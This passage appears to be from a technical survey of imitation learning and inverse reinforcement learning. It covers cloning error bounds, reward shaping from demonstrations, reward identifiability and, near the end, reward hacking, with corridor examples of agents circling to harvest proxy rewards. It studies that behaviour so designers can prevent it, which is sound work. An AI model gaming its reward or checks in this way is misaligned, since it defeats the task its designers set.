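Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the quadratic term is partly a result of how researchers had analysed cloning. The standard analysis counts how often the clone picks the wrong action in the expert's states, and then adds a factor of $T$ for the shift to the clone's own states. Foster and colleagues instead study cloning with the logarithmic loss, which maximises the probability of the demonstrated actions and is already the usual choice in practice. For an expert who always takes the same action in a given state, they prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$,

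$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $\hat\pi$ is the cloned policy, $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, and $R$ is the largest possible total reward in an episode. The episode length $T$ doesn't appear in the bound. If every step can earn up to 1, $R$ is at most $T$ and the bound grows linearly with $T$, but if the only reward is 1 at the goal, $R$ is 1 however long the episode lasts.

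The proof uses whole trajectories. Until their first disagreement, the clone and the expert behave identically, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them is acting. A disagreement lowers the return by at most $R$. Training with the logarithmic loss bounds this probability directly, so the proof doesn't need the extra factor for the shift in states.

This result requires the policy class to contain the expert's policy and $\log|\Pi|$ not to grow with $T$. The second condition is reasonable when one network chooses the actions at every step. Using a separate policy for each step adds a factor of $T$, which makes the loss quadratic in $T$ again when every step has a reward. The corridor is such a case, since each additional cell needs its own entry in the table. With 20 cells, the bound requires about 1,400 demonstrations to bring the loss below 0.1 with 95 per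 cent confidence, although one is enough because every demonstration passes through every cell.

Foster and colleagues also prove that no imitation algorithm, including IRL, can improve on the linear rate for every policy class, even if it knows the transition probabilities or can ask the expert for more advice during training. They mention earlier results in which IRL reduces the dependence on $T$, so such gains must depend on the policy class. If the expert acts partly at random and every step has a reward, the number of demonstrations needed can be quadratic in $T$ for any algorithm.

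In experiments on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's loss, as a share of the total reward, did not grow with episode length. The experts were policies trained by reinforcement learning, and a similar network can probably reproduce such policies well. But human experts often act on information that the learner doesn't have.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) tests the first condition on tasks in which the learner can't observe the full state, so its policies may be unable to match the expert's. Cloning's loss grew strongly with episode length. The loss grew less for DAgger, which asks the expert what to do in states the learner has reached. The study suggests that the main cause of this growth is the mismatch between the policy class and the expert, not a shortage of demonstrations. Cloning was competitive on a simulated walker but not on a humanoid or a dog.

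Continuous actions raise a separate difficulty because a robot's joint angles will never match the expert's exactly. The probability of any disagreement with a deterministic expert is therefore always 1. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) makes a similar objection to applying the result to continuous control. It cites a proof by Simchowitz and colleagues that errors there can compound exponentially, and that no change to the learning procedure prevents this in general. As remedies, it proposes having the policy commit to several actions at a time and collecting demonstrations that explore around the expert's path, neither of which requires an inferred reward.

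For these reasons, a cloned policy's failure does not by itself justify IRL. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, recommends checking whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets, how many past observations and future actions the policy handles at once, how the policy was trained, and whether conditions have changed since the demonstrations were recorded. It also notes that policies learned offline from human demonstrations have solved tasks on which the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison failed.

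## Combining demonstrations with the task's own reward

In a sparse-reward problem, the designer usually knows exactly what counts as success. A reward of 1 for getting a puck into a slot specifies a robot's task correctly, and the robot lacks only guidance along the way. If it trains only on a reward inferred from demonstrations, any error in that reward becomes an error in the task, and even a perfect match to the expert includes the expert's detours. By keeping the goal reward, the designer can use the demonstrations for guidance and still judge policies by whether they succeed.

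### An inferred reward as a potential

Suay, Brys and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from Demonstration for Shaping through Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, infer a reward from demonstrations and then use it as a potential. Their IRL method needs only recorded trajectories, not transition probabilities, and returns a weighted sum of state features. In the static version, this sum is the potential:

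$$\Phi(s) = w \cdot f(s), \qquad F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent trains on the task's reward plus $F$.

In the three-cell corridor, for example, a single maximum entropy update with one feature per cell gave rewards of −1, 0.25 and 0.75. Suppose these rewards are the potential, with 0 outside the corridor and no discounting. Moving from cell 1 to cell 2 then earns 1.25, and moving on to cell 3 earns 0.5. A wrong press in cell 3 sends the agent back to cell 1 and earns −1.75, so circling earns nothing overall. Leaving earns $1 - 0.75 = 0.25$, far better than the −1.75 for the wrong button.

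Even badly wrong weights don't change which policy is best, because the shaping is potential-based. But they can make that policy much harder to find, as happens in the corridor when the potential falls towards the exit.

An accurate reward can also be useless as a potential. Suppose IRL recovers the corridor's true reward, which is 1 outside and 0 elsewhere. Used as a potential, this reward is 0 in every cell. The potential must also be 0 outside because the episode ends there, so the shaping reward is 0 everywhere. The ideal potential is the value function, and an inferred reward helps only to the extent that it resembles the value function.

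The dynamic version of the method tries to turn the inferred reward, $R_{\text{IRL}}$, into long-run values. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second table of action values, $\Phi(s,a)$, for the reward $-R_{\text{IRL}}$, and uses this table as a potential that changes over time. Once the table has converged, it satisfies on average

$$\Phi(s,a) = -R_{\text{IRL}} + \gamma\,\Phi(s',a'), \qquad \text{so} \qquad F = \gamma\,\Phi(s',a') - \Phi(s,a) = R_{\text{IRL}}.$$

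Suay and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that this also preserves the optimal policy, but the last equation gives reason to doubt it. An agent that maximises the task's reward plus $F$ ends up maximising the task's reward plus the inferred reward, so if the inferred reward is 0.1 per forward press, the agent will circle. This happens because $\Phi$ now depends on the action, so it no longer shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. The agent could add $\Phi(s,a)$ back before comparing actions, but after convergence that would also cancel the guidance.

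The experiments used 10 demonstrations in a maze and 10 in a version of Super Mario Bros. Two rival methods used the demonstrations without IRL. One summarised them as rules and used these to set the starting action values. The other built a potential from how closely a state and action resembled a demonstrated pair. The table shows how many episodes each agent needed to overtake the demonstrator.

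| Method | Maze | Mario |
|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations | 110 | 11,000 |
| Static IRL potential | 90 | 10,000 |
| Dynamic IRL potential | 115 | 4,000 |
| Rules as starting values | 135 | not within 20,000 |
| Similarity as a potential | 136 | 12,000 |

On this measure, the best IRL version beat both rivals in each task. The results for total reward over training were similar, except that the static potential only tied with the similarity potential in Mario. But one maze result favours direct use. The agent that started from rules averaged −165 in its first episode, as good as the best average any method had reached by the end, so someone who wanted a working policy could have stopped there. The agent then got worse because the reward of −1 per step lowered its estimates for the good actions, which led it to try others.

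The static IRL agent had the worst first episode, scoring −7,973, compared with −3,730 for the agent without demonstrations. Its potential was linear in the agent's coordinates and so sloped the same way everywhere, which may have driven the agent into walls, at a penalty of 10 per collision. The agent still recovered and learned fastest.

Agents without demonstrations learned both tasks, so neither task's reward was too sparse to learn from. Mario, for example, also rewards coins and defeated enemies. The study is therefore evidence that an inferred potential can speed up learning, but not that it can make an otherwise unlearnable task learnable.

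### A potential built from distances to a demonstration

Koprulu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Dynamics-Aware Reward Synthesis*, skip the inferred reward and estimate a value function directly. A demonstration with a final step $H$ already contains the values of its own states: the state at step $t$ is worth $\gamma^{H-t}$ to an agent that follows the expert from there. For states off the demonstration, the agent needs to know how hard it is to get back. Straight-line distance can mislead it, so Koprulu and colleagues train a network on earlier experience from other tasks to estimate $\tilde V(s; s_t)$, which is larger the fewer steps it takes to get from $s$ to a nearby state $s_t$. The potential is

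$$\Phi(s) = \max_t \big[\gamma^{H-t} + \tilde V(s; s_t)\big],$$

where $t$ ranges over the demonstrated states within reach. It favours states from which the agent can quickly join the demonstration at a late point. (A true discounted value would multiply the two terms, not add them, but potential-based shaping tolerates this.) The formula needs only the expert's states, so a person could demonstrate a pushing task by moving the object by hand.

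In the experiments, a simulated robot arm had to push a puck into a slot with walls on three sides. The researchers gave the agent one demonstration for each area where the puck could start. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over 10 trained agents. For the last column, the agent had to infer the puck's position from a cloud of 3D points.

| Method | One start area | Two start areas | One area, point cloud |
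|---|---|---|---|
| Potential only | 88 | 95 | 93 |
| Potential, with demonstrations in replay memory | 99 | 77 | 94 |
| Demonstrations in replay memory only | 30 | 47 | 85 |
| GAIL | 40 | 24 | 71 |
| Cloning, same demonstrations | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cloning, 100 demonstrations | 51 | 22 | 0 |

The demonstrations took about 100 steps. The shaped agents learned to finish in about 30, while GAIL needed about 90 even when it succeeded. This speed is the main advantage of keeping the goal reward. The demonstrations helped the agent find the slot, and the discounted reward for success then favoured a shorter route.

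But the comparison doesn't show that shaping makes better use of the same data. The network behind the potential had already learned from extensive practice at pushing a puck up to 10 centimetres in an environment without the slot. The other agents lacked this practice, and pushing is much of what they had to learn.

Koprulu and colleagues also tried gradually raising the training discount factor from 0. At 0, the agent takes whichever action raises the potential most, which works if the potential is good everywhere. The schedule had mixed effects on final success. For agents that had only the potential, it lowered average success from 88 to 69 per cent with one start area and from 95 to 76 per cent with two.

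### Phasing out the inferred reward

Potential-based shaping keeps the right optimum throughout training. Bajaj, Sharon and Stone (2023), in *Task Phasing*, allow a wrong optimum at first and then remove it. They infer a dense reward $R_d$ from demonstrations with AIRL and train on

$$R_\beta = (1-\beta)\,R_d + R,$$

where $R$ is the task's own reward. They raise $\beta$ from 0 to 1 in small steps and continue training the same policy after each one, so only the task's reward remains at the end.

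They prove that if each round finds the best policy for its $R_\beta$, the true return never falls from one round to the next. Let $\pi$ be the best policy at some $\beta$ and $\pi'$ the best at a larger $\beta'$. Write $D$ for a policy's return under $R_d$ and $J$ for its return under $R$. Since each policy is the best for its own mixture,

$$(1-\beta)(D_\pi - D_{\pi'}) + (J_\pi - J_{\pi'}) \geq 0, \qquad (1-\beta')(D_{\pi'} - D_\pi) + (J_{\pi'} - J_\pi) \geq 0.$$

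Adding the two inequalities gives $(\beta' - \beta)(D_\pi - D_{\pi'}) \geq 0$, so the later policy earns no more of the inferred reward than the earlier one. The second inequality then implies that the later policy's true return is at least as high as the earlier one's.

However, the true return may improve in a sudden jump. Suppose $R_d$ is the bonus of 0.1 for every forward press in the 20-cell corridor, with 200 presses per episode. Circling earns $19(1-\beta)$ and leaving directly earns $2(1-\beta) + 1$, so circling remains the best policy until the bonus has shrunk by about 94 per cent, after which leaving directly is better. The switch is easy in the corridor because the circling agent is already next to the exit. In general, the new best policy may be very different from the old one. Bajaj and colleagues give an example in which the agent must change its first move halfway through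 the phasing, and they acknowledge that retraining at such a point can be as hard as learning from scratch. They reduce the problem by rewarding randomness in the policy, which makes the change more gradual.

Their second method, temporal phasing, does not infer a reward. A demonstrator controls the agent for most steps at first, and the learner controls a growing share of them as training proceeds. In the experiments, the demonstrator was a hand-written program that the learner could query in any state, which is a stronger resource than a set of recordings.

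They tested both methods on a tank game in which each side tries to capture the other's flag, and on two simulated robot tasks, picking up a block and sliding one to a target. Phasing out the inferred reward gave the best results on both robot tasks and beat the demonstrator. In the tank game, the learner trained this way got stuck in a poor strategy. It still stole the flag about five times per episode but lost more often than it won. Temporal phasing beat the demonstrator in the tank game but failed on the robot tasks, where the learner never took over more than about half of the steps, because one wrong move can drop the block or push it out of reach.

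One baseline combined demonstrations with hindsight relabelling. It learned reasonable policies, but in each task the better phasing method outperformed it. This is some evidence for the inferred reward on the robot tasks. However, Bajaj and colleagues averaged only three training runs per method, and they report learning curves of average scores instead of success rates.

### Predicting how much time has passed

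A video of an expert contains no actions, but the order of its frames gives a rough measure of progress. Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, train a network on pairs of frames from such videos. For frames $u$ and $v$ of a video with $T$ frames, it has to predict

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v-u}{T-1},$$

which is positive if $v$ comes later and negative if it comes earlier. Most training pairs are close together, because the network must later judge single steps. When the agent acts, its reward for each step is the predicted distance from the previous frame to the current one, plus a bonus if the task is complete.

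Training on reversed pairs guards against harvesting. A demonstration of the 20-cell corridor has 21 frames, so a correct press earns $1/20 = 0.05$. A wrong press in cell 20 returns the agent to cell 1, and because the network has also seen that pair in reverse, it predicts −0.95. This cancels the reward from the 19 correct presses, so a circuit earns nothing. A network trained only on forward pairs, with predictions between 0 and 1, could not penalize going back. A circuit would then earn at least 0.95, and ten circuits would earn more than leaving unless the bonus for success were very large. When Liu and colleagues removed the reversed pairs, performance fell sharply on two tasks in which the robot often fails to grasp an object.

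This reward resembles a difference of potentials but lacks the same guarantee. The network predicts a number for each pair of frames, and nothing forces those numbers to cancel around a loop. The formula also omits the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.99$, even perfect predictions leave a gain of about 0.08 per circuit in the corridor, because the agent collects its small gains before it receives the large penalty. Liu and colleagues tried variants that score each frame and reward the difference between successive scores, which is closer to a true potential. These did worse, possibly because stronger protection against loops weakens the signal.

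The method also has trouble with tasks where the robot moves back and forth. If a hand passes the same point on its way to a drawer and on its way back, the two images look alike, and the network can only average the two stages of the task. Liu and colleagues suggest giving the network several recent frames instead of one.

With 100 videos per task, TimeRewarder reached nearly perfect success on nine of 10 simulated tasks from Meta-World, a standard set of robot-arm problems, after 200,000 environment steps. On nine tasks, it also learned better than agents trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense reward. On three tasks, a single robot video was not enough, but adding 20 videos of a person doing the task improved success substantially.

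The agents needed the goal reward to finish the tasks. When Liu and colleagues removed this bonus for success and trained on predicted progress alone, the agents completed parts of the tasks but had no successes within the same 200,000 steps.

Most of the baselines also learned from videos, so the study doesn't test an agent with expert transitions in its replay memory. Such an agent would need to know the expert's actions, so this method can't be used when only video exists, and learning a reward is then much more attractive.

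### Dividing the task into stages

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stage-Transition Dense Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, measure progress in stages such as approaching, grasping and placing. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, splits each expert video into $K$ stages. One network then learns to predict the current stage $k$, counted from 0, from the last few frames. A second learns to predict what fraction $p$ of that stage is complete. The reward at each step is 1 if the task is complete, and otherwise

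$$\frac{k + p}{K}.$$

This reward depends on how advanced the agent's current state is rather than on whether the agent has just advanced, so it isn't potential-based. It has the same form as the rewards that Marklund and colleagues warned about, and whether it is safe depends on what happens after success. Suppose the reward for reaching cell $n$ of the 20-cell corridor is $(n-1)/20$. A circuit earns 9.5, so ten circuits in an episode of 200 presses earn 95. If the episode ends when the agent leaves, leaving directly earns only 10.5, so the agent will circle. But if the episode continues and gives a reward of 1 for every remaining press, leaving directly earns 190.5 and is the best policy.

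Yang and colleagues concentrate on a different loophole, which arises when the networks' estimates are wrong. If the recent frames look unfamiliar, the program returns to the first stage, and if the current view is too far from the demonstrations, it sets $p$ to 0. In tasks that involve grasping, a separate network has to confirm a stable grasp before the stage can advance. Without this check, the reward rose before the robot had hold of the object, and agents often moved an empty gripper towards the target or dropped the object on the way.

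They trained agents on 14 simulated tasks with 30 demonstrations each. For three of the tasks, they also trained Diffusion Policy, a behavioural cloning method, on the same demonstrations. The success rates, in percent, were as follows.

| Task | Stage reward | Diffusion Policy | Hand-written dense reward | Goal reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull a cube | 95.9 | 12.0 | 95.5 | 0.0 |
| Push a cube | 94.3 | 12.9 | 93.1 | 0.0 |
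| Pick up a cube | 63.2 | 6.0 | 96.1 | 1.0 |

Here the learned reward clearly beat direct imitation, and the last column shows that the goal reward alone was not enough. But the cloned policy never practised in the environment, while the other agents trained there by trial and error. A fairer comparison would include an agent given the demonstrations, the goal reward and the same amount of practice. The cube-picking task also shows that a hand-written reward can be much better than a learned one. With a real robot, Yang and colleagues used the learned reward only to score recorded videos, so they have not yet shown that it can train a robot outside simulation.

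### Learning from failed attempts

An agent with a sparse reward often fails, and most methods that infer a reward treat these failures only as behaviour that differs from the expert's. *TW-CRL* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses them to find "trap states", from which the agent can no longer reach the goal, for example because a block has fallen off the table.

They train a network to predict a label for each state. In a successful run of $T$ steps, the label at step $t$ is $w(t)$, and in a failed run it is $-w(t)$, where

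$$w(t) = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{e^{\alpha t}-1}{e^{\alpha T}-1}\right)^{t}.$$

The weight rises from 0 to 1 over a run because states near the end probably had more to do with the outcome. With $T = 20$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, for example, the weight is 0.15 at step 5 and 0.72 at step 10. The method starts with successful demonstrations, trains a policy on the network's output, adds the policy's successes and failures to the data, and repeats.

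The policy never trains on the task's reward directly. The task's test of success determines which runs count as successes, and so how their states are labeled. The learned reward is not potential-based either, and an agent could collect it by lingering in a state with a positive label. But a run that lingers until time runs out counts as a failure, so its late states get negative labels in the next round. As in the outer loop of IRL, this relabeling protects against lingering only while the reward keeps changing. Relabeling can also do harm, because a state on the only route to the goal may get a negative reward if many failed runs end there.

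Li and colleagues tested the method in eight environments, with 5 demonstrations for a simple maze, 35 for each of two mazes with traps, and 10 for two robot-arm tasks. They report average returns, not success rates. In one trap maze, the agent averaged 253, compared with 196 for the best of six baselines and 159 for GAIL. In the other, it averaged 201, compared with 114 for the best baseline. The differences were negligible in a continuous version of Mountain Car and in a task where an arm just reaches for a point. In the first trap maze, the agent also found a shortcut that no demonstration contained, which was possible because the early states of a run have labels close to zero, so the reward doesn't confine the agent to the expert's route.

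Using both successes and failures worked better than using either alone. None of the six baselines used demonstrations directly, through behavioural cloning or a replay memory, so the results suggest that this reward works better than other learned rewards but don't show whether learning a reward was necessary.

### Expert transitions with their real rewards

When the demonstrations include actions and the goal reward is known, a designer can give both to the learning algorithm without inferring a reward. Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations (DQfD), which Hester, Vecerik and colleagues published in 2018, permanently keeps the expert's transitions and the rewards the expert received in the agent's replay memory. As in SQIL, value can spread back from the end of the demonstration before the agent has reached the goal on its own.

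SQIL replaces the task's reward with a constant 1 for the expert's transitions and 0 for the agent's. DQfD uses the task's own reward for both, so a press by the expert and an identical press by the agent earn the same reward, and circling earns nothing.

Demonstrations provide no examples of actions the expert never took. In a table whose entries start at zero, the wrong buttons stay at zero while the right ones rise, but a neural network may assign a high value to a wrong button. DQfD therefore adds a training penalty whenever the value of the expert's action doesn't exceed the values of the alternatives by a fixed margin, much as maximum-margin planning does for paths. This penalty pushes the agent to imitate the expert whether or not she was right. A later method by Nair and colleagues, which Bajaj and colleagues used as a baseline, applies its imitation penalty only where the agent estimates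 a higher value for the expert's action than for its policy's. The agent can then use the goal reward to learn not to follow a bad demonstration.

In the puck experiment, replaying demonstrations worked well in one setting and poorly in another. With point clouds, agents given only replayed demonstrations succeeded 85 per cent of the time on average, close to the shaped agents. With exact positions and one start area, the average was 30 per cent and the median was 0, so at least half of the agents never succeeded. One demonstration shows the route to the goal, but not what to do when the puck slips off it. A potential can still guide the agent there, if the designer can measure the distance back to the route well.

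### Restarting along one demonstration

Salimans and Chen (2018) used a single demonstration to train an agent on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where rewards are rare. The agent starts each episode from a saved state near the end of the demonstration and learns from the game's own score rather than by imitating the demonstrator's actions. Each time it does about as well as the demonstrator from that point, the starting point moves back a little, until the agent can play from the beginning.

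This uses the same expert resets as IRL but trains the agent on the goal reward, and it again lets the agent learn the corridor one button at a time.

The agent needs only the states from the demonstration, and it can improve on the demonstration because it can take any route that scores at least as well. Like other methods that rely on resets, this one suits games better than real robots, because an emulator can restore a saved state exactly. An inferred reward could add little here, because the agent is never far from the true reward.

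### Reading values off a demonstration

The simplest method of all writes the demonstration into the agent's starting estimates. Basiri Azad and Boedecker (2025), in *Fill in the Blanks*, take successful demonstrations of a task that pays 1 at the end, and set

$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \gamma^{T-t}$$

for every demonstrated state and action, where $T$ is the final step. All other estimates start at zero, and ordinary Q-learning takes over from there. One perfect demonstration of the corridor gives every correct button its exact value, so an agent that always picks the higher estimate leaves on its first attempt.

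The method can also cope with a demonstrator who makes mistakes. The expert's one wrong press in cell 10 lengthened her run to 30 presses, and matching feature counts reproduces that mistake. With $\gamma = 0.95$, her wrong press came 20 presses before the reward and gets a value of $0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$, while her later correct press in the same cell came 10 presses before it and gets $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. The agent therefore prefers the correct button. The time remaining until the reward shows which press was the mistake, but IRL discards this information when it treats all of the expert's actions as equally good.

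In a deterministic environment, a slow but successful demonstration gives a value estimate that is at most the optimal value, and further learning can raise the estimate. In a stochastic environment, a lucky demonstration can give an estimate that is too high, which the agent has to correct by trial and error.

Wiewiora argued that potential-based shaping with a table amounts to choosing different starting estimates. This method sets those estimates directly. It can also give the two buttons in a cell different starting values, which a potential that depends only on the state cannot do.

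Basiri Azad and Boedecker estimate the benefit of a demonstration by how much it lowers an agent's chance of picking a wrong action, averaged over all states. In a 3 by 3 grid with four actions, an agent with no information is wrong 75 per cent of the time. If one demonstration covers five of the nine squares and the agent acts at random 10 per cent of the time, this falls to 37.5 per cent. In a large environment, one demonstration covers a tiny share of the states, so the average barely falls. This understates how much the demonstration helps, because an agent that starts with good estimates along the expert's path spends most of its time near that path.

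Long tasks need a discount factor close to 1. At 100 steps from the goal, the starting value is 0.37 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only about 0.006 with $\gamma = 0.95$, which is easily lost among a neural network's random initial outputs. The network may also overestimate the value of actions far from the demonstrations, and it may forget the demonstrated values because nearly all of the agent's early experience has zero reward. To counter overestimation, Basiri Azad and Boedecker have the network choose among fixed ranges of values, which is easy when no value can exceed 1. To counter forgetting, they pair every update on new experience with one on the demonstrations. They report faster learning than standard baselines on simulated benchmarks, using three random seeds.

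## When the inferred reward is wrong

A designer who keeps the goal reward can tell when an inferred reward is faulty, because the agent's success rate falls. Training only on the inferred reward removes this check. The inferred reward may be one of many that fit the demonstrations, and may be the wrong one once the environment changes. It may let the agent earn more by repeating a loop of actions than by finishing the task. It may also reward mistakes the expert made in the demonstrations.

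### Which rewards fit the same behaviour

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, work out which changes to a reward leave an expert's behaviour the same, so that even unlimited demonstrations could not reveal them. Suppose the expert always acts optimally, and sometimes takes each of the best actions when several tie. A new reward $R_2$ then fits her policy exactly when some function $\Psi$ of the state satisfies

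$$E_{s'}\big[R_2(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Psi(s')\big] \leq \Psi(s),$$

with equality for her actions and no others. $\Psi$ is the value function under $R_2$, so the reward can change by any amount as long as the same actions stay on top. In the corridor, a reward of −1 for every wrong press passes with $\Psi = 0$ everywhere.

A noisy expert, who takes better actions more often but not always, reveals more about the reward than one who always takes the best action, because the frequencies show how much better each action is. Two kinds of change to the reward still cannot be detected from behaviour: potential-based shaping, and redistributing the reward among the states an action can lead to while keeping its average the same. For example, if a button leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, rewards of 1 and 1 for the rooms fit the same behaviour as 2 and 0. A transition that never happens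 can have any reward, because it doesn't affect the average.

Recorded trajectories of an optimal expert are consistent with even more reward functions, because they barely constrain the reward in states she never visits. The inferred reward only has to make leaving her path no better than staying on it.

In the original environment, this ambiguity does not harm an agent that finds an optimal policy. Skalse and colleagues show that demonstrations from an optimal or a noisy expert contain enough information to compute such a policy. They assume unlimited data and an expert who behaves exactly as the algorithm supposes. They also note that practical algorithms may not reach an optimum, and then the ranking of the other policies matters too.

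As the corridor's candidate rewards showed, though, rewards that fit equally well can be very unequal as training signals. Cao and colleagues give a formula for every reward that fits a noisy expert's policy $\pi$:

$$f(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

Here $\lambda$ sets how noisy she is, and $v$ can be any function of the state. Each choice of $v$ gives a different reward, under which $v$ is the expert's value function. The 20-cell corridor has 40 rewards, one for each cell and button, but her policy gives only 20 independent numbers, one probability per cell, and the values of $v$ make up the other 20. If $v$ is zero everywhere, the reward is the logarithm of her action probabilities, which penalises wrong presses immediately. If $v$ is her value function for the goal reward, the formula returns the goal reward.

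### When the environment or the discount changes

The ambiguity becomes a problem when the agent uses the reward in a different environment. Suppose the left button in cell 5 always sent the expert back to cell 1. The demonstrations then never show the expert pressing left in cell 5 and arriving in cell 6, so a network could give that transition a reward of −100 without contradicting them. If somebody swaps the two buttons, the agent has to make that transition to get out, but the penalty will make it avoid cell 6.

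Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if the transitions change for some state and action, a reward that fits the old behaviour perfectly can have any expected value for that state and action in the new environment. The proof relies on rewards that depend on the next state. A reward that depends only on states and actions avoids this problem, but it can still include shaping that was correct only for the old transitions.

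A difference in discounting can cause similar damage even if the environment stays the same. Suppose the expert discounts with $\gamma = 0.5$ and wants only the reward of 1 for leaving. A reward of 0.5 for every press inside the corridor and 2 for the press that leaves explains her behaviour equally well, because it differs from hers by potential-based shaping. Under this inferred reward and her discounting, circling forever is worth 1 and leaving from cell 20 is worth 2. An agent trained on the inferred reward with $\gamma = 0.95$ values circling forever at 10, so it never leaves.

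People may not discount by a constant factor per step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) analyses noisy experts who discount in other ways, in episodes of bounded length. It proves that for any reward, another reward explains the same behaviour but has different optimal policies for an agent with a constant discount factor $\gamma$. The exception is an expert whose weight on a reward one step ahead equals $\gamma$.

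### Removing the ambiguity

An observer can narrow down the reward by watching the expert in more than one environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) calls the ambiguity removed this way "experimental" and treats the rest, such as whether every reward is multiplied by 2, as superficial. If the observer can choose any environment for the expert, the number of environments needed to determine a reward on $d$ states to within $\epsilon$ grows only as $\log(d/\epsilon)$, so doubling the number of states adds a constant number of environments.

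Noisy experts make this easier still. Cao and colleagues prove that two can be enough if they share a reward but differ in their discount factors or transition probabilities. A patient expert and an impatient one receive the same immediate reward but weight future rewards differently, so comparing their choices separates immediate from future rewards. Each policy gives one equation per state and action, with the expert's value function as the unknown. If the two settings differ enough, the reward has only one solution, up to a constant. In the corridor, where the value outside is zero, the equations for two different discount factors also determine the constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three experts and to pairs who differ only in their discount factors.

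One noisy expert with a deadline may also be enough to identify the reward. In cell 1 of the corridor, she has no reason to prefer either button with two presses left, because she cannot get out in time, but she does have a reason with 25 left. Cao and colleagues show that such changes in preference as the deadline nears identify the reward in a deterministic environment if the starting state has an action that keeps the agent there and the deadline allows at least one more step than it takes to reach the farthest state. The corridor meets both conditions with 21 presses, since the wrong button in cell 1 leaves the agent where it is.

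All these results assume that the observer knows the policies. Cao and colleagues warn that if the policies are estimated, the equations must be well conditioned, or small errors in the action probabilities will become large errors in the reward. Two nearly equal discount factors would therefore be a poor choice.

As with AIRL, identifying the reward perfectly would only recover the corridor's sparse goal reward. The same equations also give the expert's value function, which could serve as a shaping potential. But to compute it, the observer needs a noisy expert's action probabilities in every cell, and with those, the observer could copy the expert's most frequent action in each cell.

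### A frozen reward

An inferred reward can also fail in the environment it came from. If the designer of the three-cell corridor freezes the reward from the first update and reuses it in episodes of 30 presses, the agent learns to circle, as described earlier. An agent that presses at random gets out in about 91 per cent of these episodes, so training on the frozen reward is much worse than no training.

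After one more outer-loop update, leaving is again the better choice. The corridor has only three loops, one for a wrong press in each cell. They now reduce the total reward by 1, 1.275 and 2.3, so the designer could freeze the reward and use it in episodes of any length.

Larger environments have too many cycles to list, and the outer loop penalises a cycle only after some policy has followed it. The comparison with the expert must therefore continue as long as the agent is learning.

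### Why safe proxies are rare

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, ask when a designer could safely optimise a proxy, meaning a reward that stands in for the true one, without such comparisons. They call two rewards hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders:

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

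A proxy reward is unhackable with respect to the true reward if switching policies never raises the proxy while lowering the true reward. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that this almost never holds. Over all policies in a finite environment, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value.

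A policy's return is linear in its expected visits to each state and action. If two rewards differ in which changes to these visits increase the return, some small change raises the return under one reward and lowers it under the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities freely can make that change.

Even among good policies, an agent can switch to one that scores higher on the frozen reward but succeeds less often. In the three-cell corridor with three presses, suppose one agent presses the wrong button in cell 3 on 10 per cent of its visits and is otherwise perfect. It gets out in 90 per cent of episodes and averages 1.40 on the frozen reward. Another agent presses the wrong button only in cell 1, on 6 per cent of its visits. It gets out in 94 per cent of episodes but averages 1.38.

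Unhackable proxies exist for a finite set of policies. For example, eight policies each have a fixed button for each of the three cells. With three presses per episode, the only policy that gets out also earns the most on the frozen reward, so the frozen reward and the goal reward never rank any two of the eight in opposite orders. With 30 presses, they do so for circling and leaving.

Skalse and colleagues conclude that designers have to prevent reward hacking by restricting the available policies or limiting the optimisation. They write that learned rewards, including those from IRL, are "perhaps best viewed as auxiliaries to policy learning". The designer should use such a reward to train a policy in a controlled setting and validate it before deployment. Validation is easier in a sparse-reward problem than in most others, since the designer only has to count how often the agent reaches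 the goal.

The paper acknowledges that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. Its definition also counts policies that do badly on the proxy but well on the true reward, and an optimiser is unlikely to find many of these. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will probably not find a policy that solves climate change.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a less strict definition, under which a proxy is hackable if it correlates with the true reward under a reference policy but optimising it gives a lower true return than the reference policy earns. With random pressing as the reference, the frozen reward is safe in three-press episodes and hackable in 30-press ones. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this definition and proves, under its own assumptions, that the rewards its method repairs are not hackable relative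 to the reference policy. If that policy is random, a reward can pass the test and still produce an agent that is barely better than random.

### Experts who slip at random

If the expert makes mistakes, a reward that makes her behaviour optimal is wrong from the start. The usual remedy, as in maximum entropy IRL, is to assume that she is noisily rational, or Boltzmann-rational, and chooses actions with probability

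$$\pi(a \mid s) \propto e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))}.$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliable the expert is. When $\beta$ is zero, the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the expert's actions become closer to optimal. The algorithm can then treat a rare action as a probable mistake.

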